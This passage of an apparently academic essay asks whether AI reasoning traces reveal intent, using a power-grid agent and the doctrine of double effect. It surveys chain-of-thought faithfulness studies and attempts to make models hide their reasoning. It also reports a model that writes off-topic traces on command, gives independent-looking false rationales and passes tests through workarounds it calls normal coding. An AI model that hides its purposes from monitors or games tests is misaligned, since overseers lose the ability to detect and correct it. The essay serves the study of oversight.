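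By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%. Models trained to reason had much lower rates: 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models are now old, and the ranking doesn't simply follow capability. Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64,000 tokens to think instead of 1,024 slightly increased its rate, because it sometimes invented reasons for an answer when it had declined to answer with the smaller budget.

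The inconsistency might arise because rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls, and the model then reasons honestly from them. Arcuschin and colleagues say they haven't settled which way the causation runs. But in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model cited the same facts both times and changed only its argument, which differences in recall can't explain. They also found signs of the bias towards yes or no in the model's internal states before it began to reason.

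An experimenter could try a similar reversal on the grid by asking the agent whether to black out the care home to save a clinic, and then whether to black out the clinic to save the care home. Suppose the agent blacks out the care home both times, citing the number of people affected in one trace and the age of the wiring in the other. At least one of those reasons is probably a rationalisation, but this would be harder to show than in the river case because several considerations can legitimately bear on whose power to cut. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on wrong answers, which subjective questions may not have.

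The improvement in reasoning models may also not extend to biases that nobody planted. *Biases in the Blind Spot* compares two related models on loan applications. Developers had trained only one of them to reason using automatically checkable rewards, but each had three biases that it did not acknowledge, and both had biases concerning race or ethnicity. The paper suggests that a planted cue is an explicit signal that a model can recognise and report, whereas natural biases may lie deeper in what the model has learned. Giving less weight to old people's comfort than to other people's would be a natural bias, so high scores on hint tests would be poor evidence that a model's traces would reveal it.

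### Reasoning that does no work

Some traces contain steps that the answer could not have depended on. Barez and colleagues describe cases where a model made an error in its written working and still reached the right answer, without noting the correction. Following the written steps would have led to a wrong answer, so the model must have reached the right one in some other way.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, showed a related fault on a Putnam-style problem, which was to find every positive whole number *n* for which 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has a solution in positive whole numbers. The model found a solution for *n* = 1 and tried one set of values for *n* = 2, which failed. It then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every larger *n*. The answer was correct, but the trace contains no such examination. When Arcuschin and colleagues showed the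 step to the same model in a new chat, it classified the deduction as invalid.

A power-grid trace could easily contain a sentence such as "I have checked the other lines and none is suitable". The claim matters because the doctrine of double effect requires an agent that causes a foreseen harm to try to minimise it. If the rest of the trace shows no checking, the sentence is weak evidence that the agent checked.

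Researchers test whether a trace as a whole affects a model's answer by cutting it short or corrupting it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and used the answer's dependence on the trace as a proxy for faithfulness. Within one family of models, a 13-billion-parameter model scored as more faithful than both smaller and larger ones. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* questions what such scores measure. A model that can solve a problem without writing will give the same answer when its text is cut short, so it will look unfaithful even if its written steps match what it did internally.

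### Whether the trace records a decision

Most hint studies count a trace as faithful if it mentions the hint. This test is too lenient for identifying a purpose, because a trace can mention a fact without showing that the model acted on it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test: whether the trace states a decision to tailor the answer to someone's preference.

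In one scenario, the model answers a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt contains evidence that the user is liberal or conservative. The evidence may be an explicit summary of the user's views or raw material such as emails and browsing history. It may appear in the user's message or in the output of a tool that the model appears to have called. The full test has 5,000 samples with a cue like this and 100 controls without one. Besides politics, it covers ethical outlook (utilitarian or deontological), egalitarianism, deference to authority, and expertise.

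The main measure is the verbalised commitment rate: of the answers that follow the user's preference, the share whose trace records a decision to do so. Gema and colleagues also report how often this goes unrecorded:

unverbalised adoption = cue-following rate × (1 − verbalised commitment rate)

If half of all cued answers follow the preference and the trace records that decision in 60% of them, the remaining 40% are cases of unverbalised adoption. These make up 20% of all cued answers (0.5 × 0.4).

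Gema and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from eight families, including several large ones from 2026. On every model, traces recorded the decision more often when the cue was explicit than when the model had to infer it, and more often when the cue came from the user than from a tool. The gap between user and tool cues ranged from 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 to 77 on OLMo 3.1-32B. Poor comprehension doesn't seem to explain these differences. The 11 models that took a separate reading test identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time, and the advantage of explicit cues remained when the researchers compared cues of similar clarity.

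An agent on a power grid would get most of its information from raw tool output, the source that these models acknowledged least. Suppose a tool returns a maintenance log containing an email in which a manager complains that the care home never pays its bills on time. The agent might infer that the manager would not mind if the care home lost power, and choose line 7 partly to please him. If the results carry over, the trace is less likely to include this reason than if the manager had stated his opinion in the instructions.

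Asking models for better records of their reasoning didn't reliably help. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. The gap between how well the models recorded the influence of users and of tools narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models got worse at recording decisions based on the user's message. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 percentage points.

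The exact rates depend on which language model judged the traces. A second judge found more recorded decisions for every model but reproduced the main comparisons. The study also measures only whether a trace reports a decision, so a recorded decision could have had no effect on the answer.

### When a task is too hard to do without writing

The omissions in hint studies may be weak evidence about serious misbehaviour. A model can understand that a professor thinks the answer is A without any written working, so it's unsurprising that models often don't mention the hint. Planning a complicated harm is more likely to require written working.

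Korbak and colleagues argue that traces are worth reading because of how a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, handles information. For each token, information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers. A result computed near the top can't return to the lower layers unless the model writes it as text and reads it back. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, must therefore pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. Because models learn from human writing, people can usually understand what they write there.

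Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's purpose to appear in its chain of thought. The model may need to write the purpose down to carry out the task, or it may merely tend to write such things. They place more weight on the need, since further training could remove a tendency. They also concede that even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, only some of that reasoning is guaranteed to appear. The visible part could look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the model's internal states.

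METR tested the argument by making the clues harder. It first reproduced Anthropic's results, then replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, so lucky guesses were very unlikely. For each model, it kept only the problems that the model had failed in all 10 attempts. It then wrote 131 clues, which ranged from stating the answer outright to posing a puzzle. One was an email about a donkey eating pasta that required the reader to solve a brainteaser and add 4.

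To find out which clues required written reasoning, METR asked each model to solve variants of them immediately, with no reasoning. If the model assigned the right answer a probability of 1% or less, the clue counted as requiring written reasoning. The three clue types that METR took from Anthropic were so simple that the models could read off the answer at once.

Among 21,272 runs with clues that needed written reasoning, METR found only three where a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. METR also used a language model as a detector, showing it the problem, the trace and the answer but not the clue. The detector identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It still identified about 99% of the runs that used a clue when the clue was trivial and the trace often failed to mention it. An unfaithful trace can therefore still reveal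 that the model used a clue, perhaps because it is hard to write a convincing solution to a problem one hasn't solved.

METR also had professional prompt-writers spend 119 hours trying to make the models hide what they were doing. One prompt told the model to think like a caveman who never explains and gets his answers from the stars. In the resulting traces, the model gave a false account of where the numbers came from, but on hard clues it still included the arithmetic, and the detector picked up that it was not solving the original problem.

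These strong results show that omissions on easy hints don't make traces useless. But the setting makes detection easier than it would be on a power grid. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The runs with clues also used problems the model could not solve, while the runs without clues used problems it could, so the detector may have picked up differences between the two sets of problems. METR expects detection to miss simple behaviours, such as giving weight to an applicant's race or sex when reading a CV.

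METR's definition of faithfulness is also looser than double effect requires. In one of its illustrations, the clue is the expression 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to 16 and answers 23. METR calls this unfaithful in a strict sense, because the model gave a false source for the step, but faithful in a relaxed sense, because the trace contains every major step. The figure of three runs in 21,272 uses the relaxed sense. In the strict sense, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. A model could therefore write out every major step and still misrepresent the purpose of those steps.

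### Whether a harmful purpose needs written steps

The argument from necessity applies to intention only if having the intention, or acting on it, takes so much reasoning that the model has to write it out. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for plans that involve looking ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage, but they leave open whether the most serious harms generally require difficult reasoning. Some may not, especially if people routinely trust AI systems with dangerous equipment.

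In the power grid case, whether the written reasoning reflects what drives the act depends on whether the harm is a means or an end. An agent that uses the outage as a means has to work out that the reserve starts when the care home loses power, and that opening a particular switch will cut that power. A capable model could probably work out these two steps without writing them down. But each obstacle, such as the care home's battery or the technician's generator, makes the plan longer and the agent more likely to need to write out its reasoning.

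The relaxed kind of faithfulness may then be enough. A trace that covers the reserve, the battery and the switch shows that the plan relies on the outage, even if the agent also writes that it regrets the outage or is only carrying out maintenance.

A harm that the agent wants for its own sake may leave no such structure. If the agent in case A wants the residents to suffer, that preference adds no step to its plan, so the agent doesn't need to write anything extra. Its trace will be the same as the innocent one unless the model tends to write down such preferences anyway.

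METR suggests that developers could make bad behaviour harder, so that a model would have to reason in writing to carry it out. For example, the town could require several coordinated commands to cut power to any building with residents. This would help if the agent had to plan an outage that served no other purpose. It wouldn't help with line 7, because rerouting it would take the same extra commands whether the agent's reason was good or bad.

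### The fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

Models are also becoming able to do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its trace and better able to control what the trace contains.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which nobody asked the model to hide anything. A second model, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer or whether it had cheated on a programming task. Given only the trace, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar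 length.

The gap remained in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and the other on health questions in which the prompt included a patient's opinion. The planted influence shifted Astra's answers over many runs, but the trace for each answer contained an "independent-looking rationale". This is the same false purpose seen in Turpin's experiments, now in one of the most capable models available. Because the influence showed up only as a shift across runs, a single trace may not be enough to detect the fault. On the health questions, though, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor should read the answer as well as the trace.

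In the programming tests, when Astra got round a constraint to pass a test, its reasoning often described the workaround as normal modular coding, while Sol's more explicitly called it bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not regard this as necessarily deliberate concealment. But a monitor that relies on the trace's descriptions will judge the two models differently for doing the same thing.

Astra could still complete a much wider range of tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in writing. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument from necessity, because a model doesn't have to write down a plan that it can carry out without written reasoning.

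Astra can also write reasoning unrelated to the question when told to. In one example, it was asked which official was known as the masked man on the white horse and told to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug by the window, then answered correctly. More generally, when OpenAI told models to follow rules about the style or content of their traces, Astra obeyed in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

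OpenAI points out that most of its evidence about evading monitors comes from tests in which the model was told to evade them, and that Astra respects safety restrictions better than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside text about something else. If that is right, the argument from necessity still holds for hard enough tasks, though fewer tasks are now hard enough.

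Changes in architecture could reduce the number further. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers more than once so that the model can take more steps before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed, less about Astra than about competitors who might extend the technique until a model's reasoning was completely opaque. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its traces.

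### From acknowledging an influence to stating a purpose

Hint studies measure whether a trace mentions an influence, not whether it states a purpose, and a model can be influenced without having a purpose. A model that becomes more likely to answer (a) because the earlier answers were all (a) isn't aiming at (a). It may have no purpose to report, so its failure to mention the pattern doesn't show that it would also fail to mention an aim.

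Applying these results to double effect therefore assumes that models omit purposes about as often as they omit influences. A complicated means is more likely to appear in the reasoning than a simple hint, because the model has to work it out, but a standing preference may be less likely to appear, because it isn't in the prompt for the model to quote. The study by Gema and colleagues comes closest to testing whether models omit purposes, since suiting the user's politics is a kind of purpose. But doing so harms nobody in the study's scenarios, and the test doesn't distinguish means from side effects.

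The step also assumes that a trace that acknowledges a factor gives enough information about the part it played. The trace of case A includes the sentence "The care home is on line 7, so it will go dark". A hint study would count this as acknowledging the outage, but the sentence doesn't show whether the model treated the outage as a reason for or against the command. Acknowledging every planted hint would therefore not be enough for a model to pass the intention condition's test.

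### What a silent trace is worth

An agent fails the intention condition if it intended harm as either an end or a means, so a single faithful sentence revealing such a purpose can support condemning it. Clearing the agent depends on the trace being complete, because any reasoning left out could include a harmful purpose.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent with a harmful purpose states it in its trace in 25% of cases, and that an agent without one wrongly appears to state such a purpose in 1% of cases. Among 100 agents with a harmful purpose, 25 would state it and 75 wouldn't. Among 100 without one, 1 would appear to state it and 99 wouldn't.

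In a set of 200 traces, half come from agents with a harmful purpose. Of the 26 traces that state a harmful purpose, 25 come from agents that have one, so finding such a statement raises the probability of a harmful purpose from 50% to 96%. The other 174 traces are silent, but 75 of them also come from agents with a harmful purpose, so silence lowers the probability only to 43%.

In general, let *p* be the starting probability of a harmful purpose, *r* the rate at which such purposes appear when they exist, and *f* the rate at which they appear when they don't. Then:

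P(harmful purpose | statement) = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

P(harmful purpose | silence) = *p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

The table gives results for the invented rates from two starting points, and for the accuracy of METR's detector. Nobody has measured *r* or *f* for harmful purposes, so the last row assumes that a monitor could find such purposes as easily as METR's detector found clues.

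| Starting probability | Appears when real | Appears when not real | After a statement | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 1% | 96% | 43% |
| 1% | 25% | 1% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 99.3% | 3.8% | 96% | 0.7% |

A statement is almost equally strong evidence in the first and last rows, but silence is much stronger evidence in the last. The asymmetry is therefore large where models can act on a purpose without writing it down, and it could disappear where they can't. With the invented 1% rate of false statements, about 95% of harmful purposes would have to appear in traces before silence could lower the probability of a harmful purpose from 50% to below 5%.

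In the middle row, the reader ends up almost certain that the agent is innocent, but was almost certain before reading the trace. The trace adds very little, though the reader might easily credit it for that confidence. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly conclude that, for ordinary answers, traces are better for flagging unreliable outputs than for certifying good ones. Korbak and colleagues also warn that a clean trace is not strong evidence of safety when a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning.

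A stated harmful purpose is weaker evidence of intent if such statements also appear in innocent traces. If they appeared in 10% of innocent traces instead of 1%, finding one would raise the probability that the harm was intended from 50% to only 71%. In OpenAI's programming tests, the monitor sometimes wrongly flagged GPT-5.6 Sol for cheating because its trace contained a hack that it had tried and then reversed. An agent on the grid might write "I could cut the care home's supply to start the reserve", and then find a better way. A reader therefore has to check that the agent acted on the purpose it wrote down.

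Reading more traces probably wouldn't solve the problem of silence, because a model's omissions are unlikely to be independent from one night to the next. If they were, ten silent traces in a row would lower the probability from 50% to about 6%. But in the tests by Gema and colleagues, every model recorded its decisions less often when the preference came from a tool, which suggests habits that persist from one run to the next. If a model never writes down a certain kind of purpose, ten silent traces provide no more evidence than one.

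## Moral justification and rationalisation in traces

Many traces mention the harm and defend it. Suppose the trace in case B had one more sentence: "I do not intend any harm to the residents, and my only aim is to protect the hospital's patients." How strongly this sentence supports the claim that the harm was merely foreseen depends on how models write when a choice involves harm, and on how closely their justifications are connected to their choices.

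### Reasons written before and after a choice

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave language models 640 versions of one emergency. A self-driving car with failed brakes is about to kill one of two people or groups, and the model must choose which to save. The versions vary the size of the groups and the people's age, gender, social status and fitness. In one condition the model reasons step by step before deciding, and in the other it decides first and then explains.

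Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each piece of reasoning with one or more of 16 rationales. Eight concern outcomes, such as saving the most lives or saving the person who will live longest. The other eight mostly concern duties, rights and fairness, such as protecting the vulnerable or following the law. On a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, Gemini's labels agreed fairly well with theirs (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect).

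The main measure is the share of rationales about outcomes minus the share about duties, so it runs from −1 (all duties) to +1 (all outcomes). The table gives averages across the models.

| What distinguished the people | Reasoning before the decision | Explanation after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| Social status | −0.042 | 0.103 |
| Fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 |
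| All dilemmas | 0.052 | 0.230 |

Overall, explanations written after the decision leaned further towards outcomes than the reasoning before it, by 0.178. If every label belongs to either outcomes or duties, about 53% of the rationales before the decision concerned outcomes, compared with about 62% afterwards. The earlier reasoning favoured duties, as Samway and colleagues describe it, only in comparison with the later explanations.

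Models trained to reason at length leaned towards outcomes even before deciding. In five of six comparisons with a similar ordinary model, the reasoning model gave a larger share of rationales about outcomes. For example, QwQ 32B scored 0.18, against −0.09 for Qwen 2.5 32B. Agents that act on the world are more likely to use reasoning models, so the lean towards duties may not apply to their traces.

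Whether the models reasoned or decided first changed their choices as well as their reasons. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, they scored 0.792 when they reasoned first and 0.641 when they decided first. The two sets of reasons therefore belong to partly different decisions, so the shift in reasons alone doesn't establish rationalisation, in which a model chooses for one reason and then defends the choice with another. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model that decides first relies more on associations it learned in training, such as those between kinds of people and their worth, and then builds a case from outcomes. Testing this would require comparing the reasons given for identical choices.

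An explanation written after a decision cannot have caused it, though it may still accurately describe what did. Traces from long agent runs contain reasoning from both before and after decisions, because the agent reasons, sends a command, reads the result and reasons again. If an agent operating a power grid first mentions residents' safety after it has opened a switch, that passage is an explanation after the fact, even though it appears in the middle of the trace. A monitor should therefore compare the time of each justification with the command log.

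### Labels that miss the distinction

None of the 16 rationales records whether a harm is a means or a side effect, although Kleiman-Weiner had earlier worked with Halpern on the formal definition of intention. Such a label would not have helped to tell the deaths in these dilemmas apart, because they are all side effects, like the outage in case A. The car has to hit someone, and nobody's death helps to save anyone else.

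The division into outcomes and duties doesn't capture double effect either, because the doctrine includes both. In case A, an agent following the doctrine might write only that more people will die if the hospital loses power, and the labelling model would record the most outcome-centred rationale on the list. The agent in case B could write the same sentence and get the same label. It could also write that hospital patients are especially vulnerable, which would be labelled a duty, and still use the care home's outage as a means. So the study can't show whether models reason by double effect.

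An earlier paper, *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), did vary whether a harm was a means or a side effect, and whether it was avoidable or bound to happen anyway. People rated the act less permissible, and the harm more intended, when the harm was avoidable and a means. GPT-4's and Claude 2's ratings correlated with people's. The two models' ratings correlated with each other much more strongly on permissibility (0.63) than on intention (0.30).

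These ratings were of acts by characters in a story. A model may draw the distinction correctly for someone else's act but ignore it for its own, as people often do.

### Reasons that don't fit the choice

Sometimes the stated reason doesn't support the choice. In one response that Samway and colleagues reprint, a model has to save either five men or five homeless people. It writes that a random choice would be the least biased, but that it may be slightly better to pick the group with higher social standing, and then it saves the homeless people. The labelling model recorded "save the underprivileged" as one of the response's rationales, the opposite of the reason the response gave.

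*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) counts some mismatches between stated reasons and choices in traces where models chose to save the smaller of two groups. When nothing in the prompt pushed them toward that choice, 28.0% of the traces relied mainly on potential years of life, which makes sense if the smaller group is younger. But in 11.4%, or roughly 38 traces, the main reason was that the choice would save more lives. Some of those models may have mixed up the options, but a monitor that trusted the stated reason would still have been wrong about which group the model saved.

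More encouragingly, the same study found that when the prompt did push models towards the smaller group and they chose it, most of the traces with a clear main reason cited the push. That is a higher rate of disclosure than in many of the hint experiments.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured more broadly how well models' reasons fit their choices. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the trolley problem, a lifeboat with too little room and a promise that someone might have to break, and recorded which action each model chose. A judging model placed each of more than 600 responses on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying universal principles.

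Stated reasoning and choice were broadly aligned, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). But some models combined higher-stage moral reasoning with choices that Kasat and colleagues regarded as typical of lower stages, a mismatch they call "moral decoupling". It was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

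The idea of decoupling depends on assigning stages to actions, which is difficult. In one analysis, Kasat and colleagues treat breaking a rule as the choice expected of someone who reasons at the highest stages. But a person can also keep a rule on principle. Someone who refuses to push a man off a footbridge because it would use him as a means has a highly principled reason, yet the refusal would count as a mismatch in this analysis. An agent may therefore be scored as incoherent precisely when it has applied the doctrine of double effect.

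The scores have other weaknesses. Models did all the judging, and the researchers compared three of these judges with one another but not with people. They acknowledge that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble the language that developers reward in training, so high scores may show only that the scale and the training favour the same language. They report that the models' spread of stages differs greatly from that of human adults, but the figures conflict. One chart gives divergences from about 0.20 to 0.76, while another puts every model above 0.60. One table puts Stage 4 at 10% of all responses, but an appendix shows it in only two of the 13 models, at about 11% each, and that would make it less than 2% overall.

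The models' moral language scarcely changed with the problem, a finding that depends less on these details. Average stages ranged only from 5.28, for a dilemma about stolen food, to 5.61, for the trolley problem. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to talk like mature moral thinkers without reasoning like them, though they say their evidence cannot establish this. Either way, if talk of dignity and rights turns up in nearly every response to a dilemma, a monitor learns very little about case B from finding it in that case's trace.

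### Several moral theories in one trace

The moral theory a trace uses may be more informative than its general tone. If an agent consistently reasons from a rule against using people, a reader might expect it to follow that rule when it acts. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tracked which ethical theories appeared at each step of 3,596 responses from GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. A scoring model divided 100 points among five theories for each step, and the theory with the most points counted as dominant.

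The dominant moral theory changed from one step to the next in 55.4% to 57.7% of cases, depending on the model. Only 16.4% to 17.8% of responses kept the same theory throughout. A typical response might begin with duties, turn to the character of the person acting and then weigh consequences.

These figures describe the theories that the text invokes, not the ones that produced the answer. They may also exaggerate how much changes, because a dominant theory usually got only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small shift in emphasis can count as a switch. Huang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.859 between the scoring and human annotations, but that measure is generous here. Dividing the points equally among the five theories would already score 0.82 against the paper's example split of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0.

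The prompt also shaped the text. It required four steps, and the second was to "consider intentions and context", so all three models may have written about intentions there whether or not intentions mattered to their answers. At the third step, which asked for several perspectives, all three turned to consequences. Similarly, a power-grid agent told to consider its intentions before every command would write about them each time, even if they didn't affect its choice.

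Huang and colleagues also tested whether the models would stand by their judgements. They took 40 responses and used three kinds of persuasion on each, such as an appeal to authority. Models whose dominant theory had kept changing revised their judgement in 88.3% of the tests, while those that had kept to one theory revised it in 68.3%. With so few responses, the size of the difference is uncertain. The second figure is more useful to a monitor because it suggests that even a consistent moral argument is a poor guide to what the model will conclude under pressure.

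### When moral reasoning affects the act

Moral text in a trace can affect what a model does. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) reports an experiment on two open models, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3, in scenarios where an incentive conflicted with the model's own moral judgement. Asking the models to think about what was at stake before acting brought their actions closer to that judgement. The control was a matched request to think about something else.

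The effect may not have been specific to the incentive, since the proportional change was about the same in scenarios without it. OLMo-3 also finished its reasoning within the allotted length only 8% of the time, so the researchers mostly had to cut the reasoning off and force a decision. Still, the result is some evidence that written deliberation can change what a model does.

The town could tell the grid agent to deliberate about the residents. This might improve the agent's conduct, and would be worth doing for that reason. But the agent would then write about the residents every night, even when doing so made no difference to what it did, so a reader could infer less from finding such a passage.

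Deliberation can also mislead an agent. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that training can lead models to justify breaking their instructions while playing down the harm. They call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for stressing whatever supports the conclusion one already wants to reach.

Howe and Carroll point out that motivated reasoning is different from unfaithfulness. A trace could record the model's reasoning perfectly and still mislead a reader, because the reasoning itself was slanted. Suppose the agent in case B is inclined to cut the care home's supply and persuades itself that the residents will hardly notice. If that thought helped to produce the command, the trace is faithful, and the thought isn't a pure rationalisation in the sense used so far.

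Motivated reasoning of this kind would mostly distort the agent's judgment of the other conditions of double effect. By understating the harm, the agent makes it look proportionate, and it may avoid foreseeing the worst of it. The plan's structure stays the same, so a reader can check whether the outage was a means without accepting the agent's estimate of how bad it would be.

### Directing the intention

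People excused themselves with convenient statements of intention long before language models existed. Blaise Pascal satirised the practice in 1656, in one of a series of letters attacking the Jesuits. In the letter, a friendly monk explains their method of "directing the intention", which means choosing something permissible as the aim of an act. By this method, a servant may hold the ladder while his master climbs to a window for a sinful purpose, if the servant is thinking of his wages. A gentleman who has been struck in the face may draw his sword to protect his honour, but not to take revenge. A son may wish for his father's death if he wants the inheritance and bears his father no ill will.

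Pascal was hostile to the Jesuits, so his monk is not a fair guide to their ethics. The joke works because redirecting the intention changes nothing else; the servant, for example, still holds the same ladder. In the son's case, it doesn't even remove the bad intention. He no longer wants his father's death as an end, but he now wants it as a means to the inheritance, which the intention condition also forbids.

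The monk does refuse to deal with anyone who sins purely for the sake of sinning. But that rule concerns only ultimate ends, much like the one Alonso found in Aquinas, and it would clear the agent in case B just as easily as it clears the son.

Anscombe made a similar complaint three centuries later, although she thought Christian ethics needed double effect. In an essay on killing in war, which First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect* quotes at length, she traced the abuse of the doctrine to a mistaken psychology that had dominated philosophy since the seventeenth century. On that view, an intention is an inner act that you can produce at will, so you can make an action lawful by "making a little speech to yourself" about what you mean to be doing. Her example was a devout bomber who destroys a city and, by directing his intention, makes the deaths "accidental". She thought it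 nonsense to claim not to intend the means one has chosen.

Anscombe's book *Intention* gives a more general reason to distrust the little speech. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) explains her argument that an intention cannot be a conscious event such as saying "I hereby intend to be honest", because the same event can happen without the intention, as when a person says the words to himself as a joke. She also held that an inquiry into intention should begin with what someone physically does.

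Speaks objects to part of this argument. We may learn about electrons from the marks they leave on instruments, but electrons don't consist of those marks, and intentions could likewise be inner states that we discover through actions. Even if this objection is right, a monitor can still follow Anscombe's order of inquiry, because its task is to discover the intention, not to say what intentions are made of. Speaks also points out that self-deceived people have false beliefs about why they act, so even an agent's sincere denial might be wrong.

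One difference between a trace and the bomber's private speech is that a model reads what it has written, so the sentence "I do not intend any harm to the residents" can influence its later steps. The sentence might work as a resolution, leading the agent to look for another way to start the reserve. The reader can find out only by looking at those later steps. If they are the same as they would have been without the sentence, the agent has merely directed its intention.

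### Why a denial is weak evidence

An agent's denial that it intends a harm is evidence of innocence only to the extent that innocent agents write such denials more often than guilty ones. An agent can deny an intention without changing its plan. Training may have made these denials habitual, and the prompt may have asked for them. An agent that intended the harm and wanted to avoid being stopped would have an additional reason to write one.

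Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of agents that didn't intend a harm write a denial, and so do 60% of those that did. If a reader starts with a 50% probability that the agent intended the harm, finding a denial lowers it only to 43% (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8)). If another feature appears in the traces of 30% of agents that didn't intend the harm but only 3% of those that did, finding it lowers the probability from 50% to about 9% (0.03 / (0.03 + 0.30)). The second feature appears less often than a denial, but it is much stronger evidence that the agent didn't intend the harm.

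A denial may also be true without settling whether the harm was intended. The agent in case B could be describing its plan correctly, but its description can't solve the closeness problem.

If the denial covers the outage too, it contradicts the agent's earlier plan to cut the supply "so that the reserve starts". When a general statement about aims conflicts with a step in the plan, a reader should normally believe the step, because the agent relied on the step, not the statement, to get power to the hospital.

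### Signs that are harder to fake

The best candidate for a stronger feature is a search for less harmful options that changes the plan. On a night when line 7 is available, an agent might write: "Line 7 would black out the care home. Line 9 serves only the car park, but it needs six more switching steps, about 90 seconds. The hospital has four minutes. I will use line 9." If the agent then switches line 9, it has accepted a delay to spare the residents, which an agent that wanted them to suffer would have had no reason to do. The log records the switching, so the reader doesn't have to trust the text for the most important part.

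This feature has a basis in the doctrine itself. Under one version of the four conditions, which First Things reproduces, an agent must not will the bad effect and should get the good effect without it if possible. One would expect someone who merely accepts a harm to try to avoid it.

An agent that honestly searches for an alternative to line 7 will often find nothing better and use line 7 anyway, so a bare statement that it checked the alternatives is hardly better than a denial. If the trace lists the other lines, the load on each and why the agent rejected it, an engineer can at least test whether the reasons hold. An agent that rejects line 9 as too slow when it had ample time has either made a mistake or reasoned towards a preferred conclusion.

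In case B, even a thorough search for alternatives doesn't show that the outage was merely foreseen. Suppose the agent spends two minutes looking for another way to start the reserve, finds none and cuts the care home's supply. The search suggests that the agent didn't want the outage for its own sake, and searching may satisfy the duty to minimise harm. But the agent still used the outage as a means of starting the reserve, just as a surgeon who amputates only as a last resort still removes the leg intentionally.

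Protective steps can give more specific evidence of an agent's aims. Suppose that before the agent in case B cuts the supply, it tells the care home's staff to move a resident's ventilator to battery power and waits a minute for them to confirm. The plan still requires the outage, but the agent has given up a quarter of its time to prevent one of the outage's worst effects. It now distinguishes the outage from the suffering in its actions as well as its words. This supports the claim that the agent was not aiming at the residents' distress, though it won't satisfy someone who thinks that losing power is itself a serious harm.

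How the agent describes the harm is also informative, though less so. If its map lists 40 residents and a ventilator, but it writes in its trace of "a brief inconvenience to one building", it has played down what it had reason to know, the pattern Howe and Carroll describe. An accurate description, with the number of people and the likely length of the outage, is some evidence that the agent took the harm into account. But it doesn't show that the harm was unintended, since an agent that wanted the residents to suffer might describe their situation just as precisely.

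Finally, a principle is more credible if following it sometimes requires the agent to give something up. Kasat and colleagues propose pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding justification conflicts with the correct action, to see which one the model follows. The power grid cases are a natural pair for testing double effect. An agent that writes "I will not use the residents as a means" and reroutes line 7 in case A has given up nothing, because the principle permits the rerouting. In case B, the same principle would forbid cutting the supply if the outage is a harm that the agent may not intend, and following it would leave the hospital without power. If the agent writes the sentence there too and cuts the supply anyway, we should give the sentence no weight in either trace.

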